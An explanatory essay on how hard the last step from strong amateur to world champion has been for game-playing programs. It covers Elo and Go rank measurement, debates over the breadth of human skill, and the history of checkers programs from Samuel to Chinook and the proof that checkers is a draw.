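# How hard the last steps to world-champion play are for game-playing AI

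## The question, and how playing strength is measured

Game-playing AI covers programs that play games such as chess, Go and poker. It goes back to the early 1950s, when Claude Shannon and Alan Turing wrote about how a computer might play chess. Games suit research because they have fixed rules, clear results and human experts to compare a program with. In several of these games, programs have improved from beginner's play to beating world champions. The question here is how much more time, computing power and research a program that can beat strong amateurs needs to beat the world champion, and whether that last stretch is harder or easier than the progress before it.

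Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that programs for Go, the East Asian board game, had stayed around strong amateur level for years, and that experts expected grandmaster play to be at least ten years off. Then in March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, four games to one. An observer in 2014 could fairly have called the last stretch very long, but by 2016 it looked short.

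A stretch of improvement can be "hard" because it takes many years, because it takes a lot of compute (the number of operations a program uses in training or in choosing its moves), or because it requires a new method. Calendar time is the easiest of these to look up, but it is the hardest to interpret because it also depends on how many people are working on the game and how fast hardware is improving. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) counts more than 30 years from beginner level to superhuman play. Plaat identifies two changes of method during those years. The first, in 2006, was a kind of look-ahead based on random sampling, which brought a large gain but did not produce a champion. The second was the later addition of neural networks.

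Compute and better algorithms can also substitute for each other. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared old and new versions of one chess program in games against each other at various time limits, and attributed 30 to 50 percent of a decade's progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms. The split is rough because it comes from fast games, but it is enough to show that you can't tell from the date of a gain in playing strength whether it came from more compute or better algorithms.

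### The ladder and four milestones

A game's skill ladder ranks its players from beginner to perfect play, with each level reliably beating the one below. The final stretch is the part from strong amateur to world champion. A program passes four milestones on the way up: when it first beats strong amateurs, when it first beats a professional or master, when it first beats the champion in a match, and when it stops losing matches to any human on even terms, with no head start for either side.

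The last two milestones can be years apart. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts superhuman play at 2006, because one match win does not make a program the stronger player overall. A slightly weaker player will win a six-game match fairly often. Later results also support this view, since Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with Deep Junior in 2003.

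### Elo ratings

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master who devised it for the United States Chess Federation. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If d is the opponent's rating minus one's own, then

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Against an opponent 200 points weaker, d is −200 and E is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76 percent. Against an opponent 400 points weaker, E is 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 91 percent. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant, set at 10 for top players. A top player rated 200 points above the opponent therefore gains 2.4 points for a win and drops 7.6 for a loss.

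Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* lists the usual landmarks in chess as 2200 for a master, 2500 for the grandmaster title, and 2800 for a level that only eleven players had reached when he wrote. AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and the highest human rating at 2882. If a strong amateur is rated about 2000, the final stretch from there to the highest rating is about 880 points, compared with 1,200 from beginner to strong amateur. The formula gives the strong amateur an expected score of less than one point in a hundred games against a champion rated 2882.

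That last figure is an extrapolation, and the formula is least reliable in that range. Regan notes that even 200-point favourites score a little under 75 percent in practice. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) computed the gap between the weakest and strongest program in a group both from their direct results and by adding up the gaps between neighbours. The two figures should agree under the Elo model, but they did not.

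The model is still useful over moderate gaps because it lets us chain results together. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, in a three-game match in May 2017, but three games are too few to establish much about relative strength. Grace points out that a version from October 2017 won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a gap of about 360 points. So if the May version would have won more than 11 percent of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half. This inference assumes that results between two versions of a program carry over to a human opponent, which is plausible here but not guaranteed.

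Once a program wins nearly every game against people, those games can no longer measure its progress. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that chess engines (chess-playing programs) may go on improving for a very long time after they are strong enough to beat any human. Beyond that strength, only games between engines can show which is stronger, though that measure also has a problem.

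Elo ratings measure only the differences between players, so adding 500 points to everyone in a group changes no predictions. Ratings from two groups that never play each other therefore can't be compared directly, and Regan writes that games between computers "do not connect into the human rating system". He counts only a few hundred notable games between people and machines under standard tournament conditions over 40 years, with a dozen at most for any major version of a program. AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when an engine's rating on a Swedish list of chess computers (2902) passed Kasparov's rating on the human list (2851). That 51-point gap is weak evidence because the ratings come from separate lists.

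Ratings from human and engine pools are not strictly comparable, and the Elo labels on engines can be well off. The engine Stockfish has settings that weaken it to a stated Elo level. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) measured those levels and found that a labelled gap of 200 points, from 2400 to 2600, was worth about 100, while one of 400 points lower down was worth about 300. The measured strengths also depend on the speed of the computer. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025) describes a strict correspondence between engines and human players, based on how many moves ahead they look, as "highly elusive". Games against people are therefore better evidence that a program has passed the champion than a comparison of ratings from separate lists.

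### Go ranks and handicap stones

Go players had a scale long before Elo. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu, improve to 1 kyu, and then rise from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, which begins at roughly the level of a 7 dan amateur. Among amateurs, one rank corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before play starts. A 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the games. Professional ranks are only a quarter to a third of a stone apart, so a 9 dan professional is generally no more than two or three stones stronger than a 1 dan.

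Handicaps measure a wide gap in strength better than win rates do. If a program would lose a hundred even games in a row to the champion, its win rate shows almost nothing about how much weaker it is. If it wins half its games when given a four-stone handicap, it is four stones weaker than the champion.

A one-stone difference in strength, though, means a higher win rate among stronger players, because they are more consistent and better at turning a small lead into a win. Cauwet and colleagues cite figures that S. Ravera drew from the European rating list, on which one amateur rank is worth 100 points. Winning 75 percent of even games takes a rating lead of 400 points, or four ranks, among players from 20 kyu to 6 kyu, but only 100 points, or one rank, among players from 4 to 6 dan.

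### Counting the levels of a game

One can compare otherwise unrelated games by counting the skill levels in each, where players at one level beat those at the next level down at a fixed rate. Cauwet and colleagues define the depth of a game as the size of the longest chain of players in which each wins at least 60 percent of games against the next, a gap of about 70 Elo points. The backgammon champion William Robertie had earlier proposed a similar count. In the version published in *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (The Gammon Press, 2014), one starts with the world's best player, finds someone whom that player beats 75 percent of the time, and repeats the process down to an absolute beginner.

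| Game | Cauwet and colleagues (60 percent steps) | The Gammon Press (75 percent steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Go | at least 40 | 40 |
| Chess | at least 16 | 14 |
| Checkers | at least 8 | 8 |
| Backgammon | at least 4 | 8 |

The columns do not confirm each other independently, because Cauwet and colleagues based several of their figures partly on Robertie's table. Robertie's steps are also 2.7 times as large as theirs, so a game with 40 levels at his 75 percent threshold would have more than 100 at their 60 percent threshold. Ravera's figures for Go, which also use 75 percent, give only 13 classes of player between 20 kyu and the top, or about 35 at 60 percent. At 75 percent, chess ratings from 800 to 2882 span eleven steps, compared with twelve for Go. Much of Go's well-known lead in depth may come from mixing the two thresholds, though the comparison also depends on who counts as a beginner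 in each game.

Ravera's classes also give a first measure of the final stretch. Four of the twelve steps from 20 kyu upward, or a third, lie above 5 dan. In handicap stones, the same stretch is four or five out of nearly thirty, or about a sixth.

A deeper problem with such counts is that they depend on the choice of players. Cauwet and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd example in which a very large number of weak Go players are each given a number, encode it in their opening moves, and resign if theirs is the higher. This produces an enormous chain even though all the players are weak. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, add that the distance from best to worst tends to grow with the size of the sample. They prefer to count levels between an average pair of players, where one level means a 73 percent win rate,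 and find 1.17 for online chess and 1.44 for professional tennis. This measure still reflects who plays whom as well as the game itself, and few people would conclude from these figures that tennis is the deeper game.

The measured gap between two players also depends on the length of a contest. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* describes two hypothetical games: "deca-chess", in which the winner is whoever takes more of ten chess games, and "coin-chess", in which a three-sided coin decides whether one player wins, the other wins, or they play a game of chess. Suppose the better player wins 60 percent of single chess games and there are no draws. That player's expected score is about 73 percent at deca-chess and 53 percent at coin-chess. The Elo gap is 70 points at chess, about 175 at deca-chess and 23 at coin-chess, even though the players' knowledge is the same in each case. Robertie's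 figure for backgammon treats a 25-point match as one contest, because such a match lasts about as long as a tournament chess game.

A rating gap reflects results between players but not the effort needed to cross it, which is the most important omission for the present question. On a Go forum, one participant objected that the range from 30 to 20 kyu spans the same rating difference as the range from 1 kyu to 9 dan, and asked whether it therefore has as much depth. hyperpape, in *Playing other abstract board games?*, granted that players pass through the lower range quickly, as they do in chess between 300 and 1000, but thought the number of levels still measured "something real and important". Both have a point, because the levels are real but equal rating gaps do not all take the same effort to cross.

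Fogelson and colleagues review studies of chess, Go and several smaller games in which a program's Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in rating requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If, for illustration, every 100 points required doubling the compute, a final stretch of 800 points would require 256 times the compute that was enough for strong amateur play. A chart of rating against year will still show a steady climb, with no sign of a hard last step, if hardware gets cheaper fast enough.

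### Search, self-play and perfect play

Much of that compute goes into search, which means looking ahead through moves and replies before choosing a move. A classical program scores the positions at the end of its look-ahead with an evaluation function, a formula that puts a number on how good a position is, and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also replies as well as possible. A chess position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means about 1.5 million positions. Alpha-beta pruning, which skips replies that cannot change the choice, cuts the effective number of moves per turn to about six, according to Regan, and the 1.5 million positions to about 1,300. Riskier shortcuts cut the effective number of moves per turn to below two.

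Self-play means training a program on games against itself. The program plays, adjusts to favor the choices that led to wins, and plays again. It needs no human games to learn from, and its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so it still gets useful practice after it surpasses the best human players. This training uses a great deal of compute before the program plays anyone else.

Perfect play never gives away a result the position allows. In a game without chance or hidden information, every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, whether or not anyone knows which. Researchers have proved that checkers is a draw from the starting position. For chess, they have complete tables only for positions with up to seven pieces. These tables take up 140 terabytes and include one forced win that lasts 545 moves.

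Perfect play is the upper limit of skill, so its distance from the best humans bears on the common claim that people occupy only a narrow band of possible skill. Nobody has measured that distance in chess, but Regan argues that it may be small in rating terms. If an engine could draw half its games against any opponent, it would always score at least 25 percent, and by the Elo formula even a perfect player could be rated at most about 190 points above it. Go has almost no draws, and Regan expects its rating ceiling to be higher.

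## General claims about the human range of skill

Some people claim that humans occupy only a narrow band of possible skill, and others that the human range is wide. Both claims come from a debate about intelligence in general, but they also bear on how long a program should take to go from beating strong amateurs to beating the champion, a gap that should be short if the band is narrow. Proponents seldom state these claims as predictions about games, so one has to work out what each implies before testing it against the record.

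### The narrow band

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave the best-known version of the claim that human intelligence spans a narrow range in his May 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that we deal socially only with other humans, so our everyday scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He draws a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long stretch to their right. He puts the village idiot and Einstein close together because he is measuring distance "in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein had at most a few minor genetic differences. A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from the village idiot's than Einstein's does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the same picture in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing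 that a dumb and a clever person "have nearly indistinguishable minds".

Yudkowsky also argues that a machine built for physics could go far beyond Einstein, because evolution fitted the human brain for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, not for physics. Even with trillions of synapses firing, a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

The essay doesn't estimate how fast AI would cross the band. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, describes how others infer a speed from the picture. They argue that if the designs are so close, getting from one to the other should take little engineering effort, and progress around human level will seem very fast. Scott Alexander illustrated this with dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reached mouse level in 2020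 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might reach an average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

This inference needs two assumptions that are not part of the picture. The first is that similar designs perform similarly. AI Impacts offers runners as a counterexample, because their bodies are nearly alike but the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. The second is that a small difference in design is easy to find, but a tiny change to a program may take twenty years to think of.

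Animals do not play games like chess, so the nearest equivalent to the climb from mouse to village idiot is the climb from nothing, or from random legal moves, to the level of a human beginner. The narrow-band claim predicts that most of the work goes into reaching beginner level, that the climb from beginner to champion is short by comparison, and that the final stretch, being only part of that climb, is shorter still. The prediction is about relative length, so a game in which programs went from nothing to champion in two years would support the claim only if most of those two years went into reaching beginner level. The claim also predicts that programs will go far past the champion without slowing down, unless the game has little room left above human play.

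### The wide range

In January 2015, Katja Grace called the argument from similar brains "superficially plausible" on the AI Impacts blog. Three days later, in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, she countered it with the history of game-playing programs. Chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two. Go programs had been improving for decades and had not yet passed the best human players. Grace's later figures for Go also fit poorly with the idea that human skill spans a narrow range, since programs took at most 19 years to get from the first attempt to beginner level and then 30-odd years to reach superhuman play.

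Grace also found tasks where AI crossed the human range within years, but the clearest were easy or narrow ones, such as arithmetic. AI Impacts later added a case from image recognition, where programs took three years to go from the level of untrained people to that of trained people. Grace infers from the slower cases that general AI would also take some time to go from doing the least demanding jobs to doing AI research. Suppose a general system is a set of narrow skills, each of which rises gradually through the human range at a different time. The system's average skill would rise no faster than the individual skills.

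One of AI Impacts' cases covers only the top of the human range. IBM's program Watson took two or three years to get from the level of weaker champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating Ken Jennings, one of the best players, in 2011. AI Impacts guessed that the distance from beginner to champion is at least four times as long, so crossing the whole range would take a decade or more. That estimate assumes the same pace at lower levels, so it can't be used to judge whether the top was harder or easier than the rest.

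AI Impacts also argues from how much people's performance varies. A 1957 study of scientific laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. If a genius does many times as much as a mediocre person, the gap between them looks larger than the gap between the mediocre person and someone who does nothing.

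Such ratios measure output, but AI Impacts wants to know how hard it is to build a machine at each level. It warns that variation among people is very weak evidence about this. Every generation adds new harmful mutations to the human genome, and natural selection removes them at a limited rate, so people would differ in ability whether brains were easy or hard to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this does not mean that adding a random part would make it better, or that the machine was easy to design. As an extreme example, a brain-dead person has much the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but nobody would conclude that an AI matching the first was close to matching the second.

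The warning applies equally to the argument from similar brains, but not to the evidence from games, which is about how programs improved and does not depend on why people differ.

Grace lists reasons why that evidence might not extend beyond games. Board games and poker are similar enough that they could all be exceptions. Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, while better algorithms or more data may drive general AI. Human ways of thinking may also gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Her calculation starts with chess programs, which gain 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware. Among people, brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, and the standard deviation of brain size is about 10 percent of the average. On a logarithmic scale, doubling a brain's size is therefore a change of about seven standard deviations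 (ln 2 / 0.1 ≈ 7), which corresponds to roughly two standard deviations of intelligence. One standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 points, so if intelligence accounts for half of the variation in skill, doubling the brain adds around 300 points.

Gaining the 880 points between a 2000-rated amateur and the highest human rating would take 15 to 29 doublings of hardware at the chess programs' rate, or at least 25,000 times the hardware, but only three doublings, or eight times the hardware, at the brain's rate. The estimate for brains is very rough, because it extrapolates a correlation among people of fairly similar brain size to a brain twice as large and assumes that the extra size causes the extra intelligence. Grace herself calls the correlations problematic.

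### Where the range starts

How long programs take to cross the range of human skill depends on where one starts counting. Before he read Grace's data, Alexander had used Go to argue that this range is narrow. Programs took only six months to reach AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol if one counts from September 2015, when Alexander believed that no program had yet beaten a professional on even terms. But in 1997, almost twenty years before that win, the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone handicap.

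A post on the forum LessWrong, *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*, measures the human range from a low starting point and argues that it is very wide. It suggests that in chess the gap between the former world champion Magnus Carlsen and the median person is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median person and a dull one. Elo ratings make the upper figure hard to believe. The highest human rating is about 2,100 points above a beginner's, so if the median person plays like a beginner, a ratio of 1,000 leaves about two points between the median person and the dull one.

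One reply to the post points out that training accounts for much of a gap like this. A thousand years ago the median person could not write or do arithmetic, and schooling changed that without changing the brain. The same commenter proposed comparing how quickly people and animals learn a task that is new to all of them, and found a 1960s study of picking the odd object out of a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the quickest people 138. How wide the human range looks depends on whether the results are compared by difference or by ratio. The children are 622 trials from the quickest people and 710 from the monkeys, but they learned only about twice as fast as the monkeys, while the quickest people learned more than five times as fast as the children. The low end of the human range in this study is also made up of small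 children.

In the same discussion, the writer Gwern cited 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler on human abilities that can be measured on an absolute scale, such as running speed. The best person in a thousand usually did only two or three times as well as the worst. A range that narrow is still compatible with huge gaps in game results, for the same reason as in the deca-chess example.

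Another commenter objected that the post's author had used tasks such as inventing general relativity to show what the median person can't do. Such tasks are by definition at the extreme top of human ability, so almost everyone fails at them, however narrow the range of human skill is. Beating the world champion is a similar task, so the fact that almost nobody can do it doesn't show how much better the champion is than other players.

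A comment under another LessWrong post, *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, estimates the human range in Go in handicap stones. A reader had asked how to predict how long AI would take to cross the human range, given that Go programs took decades to reach an average level and then one project passed everyone in months. The commenter replied that Go took decades only if the range includes people who don't play. If the range is instead based on how good each person would become after extensive training, the commenter estimated that the median person could probably reach a few amateur dan, and that about ten stones would separate an unusually bad player from the best.

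This is one person's guess, but it changes the proportions a good deal. Top professionals are nearly forty stones stronger than a 30 kyu beginner. The final stretch of four or five stones is about a ninth of that distance, but almost half of the ten-stone range. A strong amateur has already gained most of what training gives, so the remaining gap is largely between people who have all worked hard at the game. If the narrow-band argument holds for natural ability but not for training, programs should climb slowly to strong amateur level and then cover the final stretch quickly.

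The commenter also guessed that doubling the size of the neural network adds about one stone for a program as strong as AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by self-play. At that rate, gaining ten stones would take a network about 1,000 times as large, and the final stretch would take one 16 to 32 times as large. But AlphaZero plays above human level, and weaker programs may need less than a doubling to gain a stone.

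The commenter attributed the sudden jump at the end mainly to a rapid increase in research effort. A project that starts at the median person's level and greatly expands its effort might well reach the best human's level within a year. General AI would have less room for such a jump because investment would already be high by the time it approached average human ability.

A self-play program also goes from random moves to superhuman play within a single training run. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* does not count such runs as fast crossings of the human range, because the first chess and Go programs at a dull person's level had appeared decades earlier. It does grant that the runs may be the better guide to how quickly a transformative AI system would cross the range. A training run shows how long the method takes once people have it, without the decades they spent finding it.

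### Why the range looks wide in some tasks

Grace's data persuaded Alexander that AI often takes decades to cross the human range, but he still found Yudkowsky's view reasonable and tried to reconcile the two. He thought harmful mutations explain why people differ, but not why the gap between an average person and Einstein should be comparable to the gap between a mouse and an average person.

Another possibility is that the brain is powerful at what it evolved for and very inefficient at everything else. Alexander imagines a girl with an expensive gaming computer whose parents have locked everything on it except the game *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it performs only a few operations a second however fast the computer is. A bad chess player may be using the brain in this way, while a master has learned to use its pattern recognition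 to see what matters on the board.

On this account, the worst human players play almost as badly as possible, so even a crude program reaches the human range early and spends most of its development there. The range should look narrow in tasks that the brain evolved for, because even the least able people do them well. Alexander himself raised driving as an objection. It relies on sight and movement, but his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

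A program whose overall skill is in the human range may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Alexander notes that long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people could still exploit weaknesses peculiar to chess programs, and a person working with a computer could beat either alone. A strong opponent will steer the game towards whatever the program does worst, so the program may have to improve its weakest ability before it can beat the champion.

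Alexander found it odd that such averages land inside the human range so often. A reader, alexsloat, answered that people hold contests against computers only where either side could win, so nobody organises one in compiling spreadsheets, for example. The same selection affects any survey of games. Games that programs mastered at once attracted little attention, and the famous ones are famous partly because humans and programs competed at them for a long time.

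Alexander thought the best explanation was that humans are so far above all other animals that even modest variation among them spans a wide range. He invents a scale on which a chimpanzee scores 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. At a steady pace, a project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would need another 45 to reach Einstein. As evidence he cites the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if measured by difference, but smaller if measured by ratio. Games can be used to test whether the human range is long, but not why, because no other animal plays them.

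Another of his readers, cnq7, attributed the slow climb to the programs' methods. Each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the work, so exponentially faster computers gave early chess programs only a steady increase in depth. AlphaGo improved suddenly because it stopped spending time on long sequences of obviously bad moves. If this is right, the pace of improvement depends on the method, and a new method can produce a jump at any level of play, whether or not it is near a champion's.

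### The 2025 argument over language models

The dispute later extended to language models. In 2025 a user on X wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein had proved completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. He added that the stretch was still less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. If so, models had barely begun to cross the gap, and nobody could yet know how long it would take.

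Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about what he had conceded. Some took the chart as a claim about elapsed time, that AI would go from one level to the other in days or weeks. The years that models spent doing better than some people and worse than others are strong evidence against this claim, and Yudkowsky confirmed that his mistake was about elapsed time. Other readers took the chart as a claim about the distance between designs, which is how the 2008 essay words it. Language models fit that claim rather well, because the best and the mediocre ones have broadly similar architectures and training and differ by a collection of refinements. Slow progress below Einstein's level also doesn't count against the essay's claim that there is a vast space above it.

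Some defenders of the view that human skill spans a narrow range blamed AI's slow progress through it on imitation. They argued that language models learn mainly from what people have written. Ordinary writing is plentiful, so training quickly brings a model to roughly ordinary ability, but further progress needs rarer data or new research. Others doubted that progress had slowed, since the length of the tasks that models could complete had kept growing steadily. Games offer a cleaner test, because some programs learn from human games and others only from self-play. If imitation is the cause, programs that learn from human games should slow down near the level of the people they learn from, and self-play programs should pass that level without slowing.

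### Predictions for games

A claim in this table may hold for calendar time and still fail for compute or new ideas.

| Claim | What games should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The human range is narrow | Reaching beginner level takes most of the work, and the climb from beginner to champion is short | Programs take longer to get from beginner to champion than they took to reach beginner level |
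| The human range is wide | Programs climb gradually from beginner to champion, usually over decades | Programs often cross the whole range within a few years |
| The range is narrow among trained players | The climb to strong amateur is slow and the final stretch is quick | Programs remain at strong amateur level about as long as they took to reach it |
| Programs have uneven abilities | Programs near champion level have weaknesses that people can exploit, and the final stretch depends on removing them | Programs reach champion level with no such weaknesses |
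| Method and effort set the pace | Strength rises steadily under one method and jumps with a new method or a much larger project | Progress slows at the same human level whatever the method or budget |
| Imitation slows programs near human level | Programs that learn from human games slow down near those players' level, and self-play programs do not | Both kinds slow down at the same level, or neither does |

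## Checkers: a champion who almost never erred

Checkers, or draughts in Britain, was the first serious game of skill in which a program took a world title from a person. Each side starts with twelve pieces on the dark squares of a chessboard. Captures are compulsory, and a piece that reaches the far row becomes a king, which can also move backwards. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the first program to 1951, beginner-level play to about 1956 and superhuman play to 1994, but warns that its data are unreliable. By those dates, programs took about four years to reach beginner level and 38 more to pass the champion, which counts against the claim that the human range is narrow. But hardly anyone worked on checkers for most of those 38 years, largely because of one game in 1962.

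### Samuel's program and the long lull

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, began his checkers program in the early 1950s. In his 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, he reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, and had to learn how much weight to give each one.

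In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM's newsletter described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) puts his highest level at the class below master.

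The game was also poorly played on both sides. It was level until Nealey's sixteenth move, which took the last guard off his back row and let the program get a king without giving anything up. The program later blundered too, but Nealey missed the draw. In a rematch by post he won one game and drew five, so the program was probably a little below strong amateur level. In the mid-1960s it lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then playing each other for the world championship.

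Journalists and some scientists nevertheless took the 1962 win to mean that computers had mastered checkers, and researchers moved on to chess. A team at Duke University still worked on checkers, and in 1977 its program PAASLOW won a game against the grandmaster Elbert Lowder but lost their short match, with two losses and two draws in the other games. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's research council why it had refused to fund his work on checkers. The official began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" The decades-long gap between Samuel's program and the first champion program was thus due much more to neglect than to the difficulty of the game.

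### How Chinook chose its moves

Schaeffer started work on the checkers program Chinook at the University of Alberta on 2 June 1989. In *One Jump Ahead*, Schaeffer (2009) recalls that he had spent ten years on chess programs, was falling behind better-funded rivals, and turned to checkers because he thought he could win there. In 1990 Chinook finished second in the US Open without losing a match. Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor who had dominated checkers since the 1950s, won the tournament, and second place gave Chinook the right to challenge him for the world title.

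Chinook's opening book held 60,000 positions by the mid-1990s. Most came from published checkers literature, and the team had the program check each of them and found hundreds of errors. Once a game left the book, Chinook used alpha-beta pruning to search about 19 moves ahead at minimum, counting each side's moves separately, and followed promising lines much further. It scored the positions at the end of the search with a formula of 25 weighted features, which the team worked out by hand with a checkers expert.

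The fourth component was a set of endgame databases, which gave the exact result of every position with few enough pieces. The team built them backwards from the end of the game:

1. List every position with one piece on the board. There are 120, and the side with the piece has won.
2. List every position with two pieces and try all the legal moves. If some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is a win. If every move leads to a win for the opponent, it is a loss.
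3. Repeat until no more positions change. The positions still without a result are draws, because neither side can force anything.
4. Go on to three pieces, where every capture leads to a position whose result is already in the database, and so on upwards.

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly ten. There are 2.5 billion with six pieces, 35 billion with seven and 406 billion with eight.

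When the search reaches a database position, the program uses the exact result instead of an estimate. If enough lines end that way, the value of the position on the board is exact as well. Compulsory captures make this happen early, because a few exchanges can reduce a crowded board to eight pieces. In one game of the 1992 title match, the search indicated a draw with all 24 pieces still on the board. The result became uncertain on the next move, but the search confirmed the draw a few moves later.

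### Tinsley's judgment becomes a calculation

Tinsley had the advantage over Chinook in positions whose outcome lay too many moves ahead for the program to search. In an exhibition game in 1990, Schaeffer had just played Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley looked up and said, "You're going to regret that." The program was looking twenty moves ahead and rated its own position better. Over the next moves its assessment fell to equality and then kept falling, until the team resigned. Schaeffer writes in *Marion Tinsley* (1996) that Chinook would have needed to look sixty moves ahead to see that the tenth move lost. Tinsley wrote in his notes that he saw the win through to the end one move later. Schaeffer attributed this judgment to Tinsley's enormous memory and decades of study.

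At the time, the databases covered six pieces. Once they covered eight, the team returned to the game and had the program prove that the last position was lost. They stored the result, did the same for the position one move earlier, and continued back to the tenth move. Tinsley had known at a glance that Chinook's move lost. Schaeffer and Lake report that by 1996 Chinook could prove this, with 18 pieces on the board, and could also prove that another move would have drawn.

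Grayson (2007), in *the next jump in artificial intelligence*, describes a position that masters had considered a win for white for 97 years, until Chinook used its databases to show in under a second that it was not.

### The matches of 1992 and 1994

Tinsley won the title match, held in London in August 1992, by four games to two, with 33 draws. Schaeffer admits in *Man Versus Machine*, his report on the match, that he had expected to lose 4–0 or 5–1. Tinsley won game 5 and missed a win in game 7, but Chinook won games 8 and 14 to take the lead. In game 18 the program froze, and the team forfeited a position that was a draw according to published analysis. Tinsley then won game 25. Chinook needed to win the last game, so the team changed the program's settings to avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated, but Tinsley won that game too.

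Without the forfeit, the score in decisive games was three to two. Even with the forfeit included, if two players were equally strong, a given player would win at least four of six decisive games about a third of the time. The match showed that the two opponents were close in strength but gave little evidence about which was stronger.

Chinook and Tinsley met again in Boston in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of his health, and within days doctors diagnosed cancer. The title went to Chinook. Tinsley died the following April, so they never settled who was stronger. Chinook went on to play Don Lafferty, probably the next-best human, and drew the first match with one win each and 18 draws. It won the second in January 1995 by one game, with 31 draws. Chinook's record of only one loss in 242 games against top players in this period is more convincing evidence of superhuman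 play than those two matches, which would not establish it alone.

### The proof that perfect play draws

Solving checkers was harder than winning the title, because a champion program needs only a good move in each position, while a proof has to allow for every reply. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that the game is a draw with perfect play.

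By then the databases covered all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces. A second program worked forwards from the start of the game and kept a tree of the positions that still needed a result. It passed these to other computers, which searched each one until they reached the databases or ran out of time. A proof that one side can at least draw needs only one good move for that side at each turn, though it must cover every move the opponent can make, so most of the game never has to be examined. The proof covered 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings. The forward search took about 10¹⁴ steps, one for every five million possible positions.

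The team took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, to build the databases for up to eight pieces, and then stopped because the rest was too large for the computers of the time. When they restarted in 2001, they built the same databases in one month. They finished the ten-piece databases in 2005 and the proof two years later, with an average of 50 computers running during the last year. The team therefore spent much of the thirteen years between Chinook's title and the proof waiting for better hardware.

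### How little room there was above Tinsley

Checkers is a draw with perfect play, so even a perfect program can win only when its opponent makes a losing mistake. Tinsley made very few, and counts of his losses between 1950 and the 1992 match range from three to five in thousands of games. This record makes him look somewhat harder to beat than he was, since Schaeffer notes that most opponents only tried to draw. Chinook took more risks and won two of its 39 games against him, or about 5 percent.

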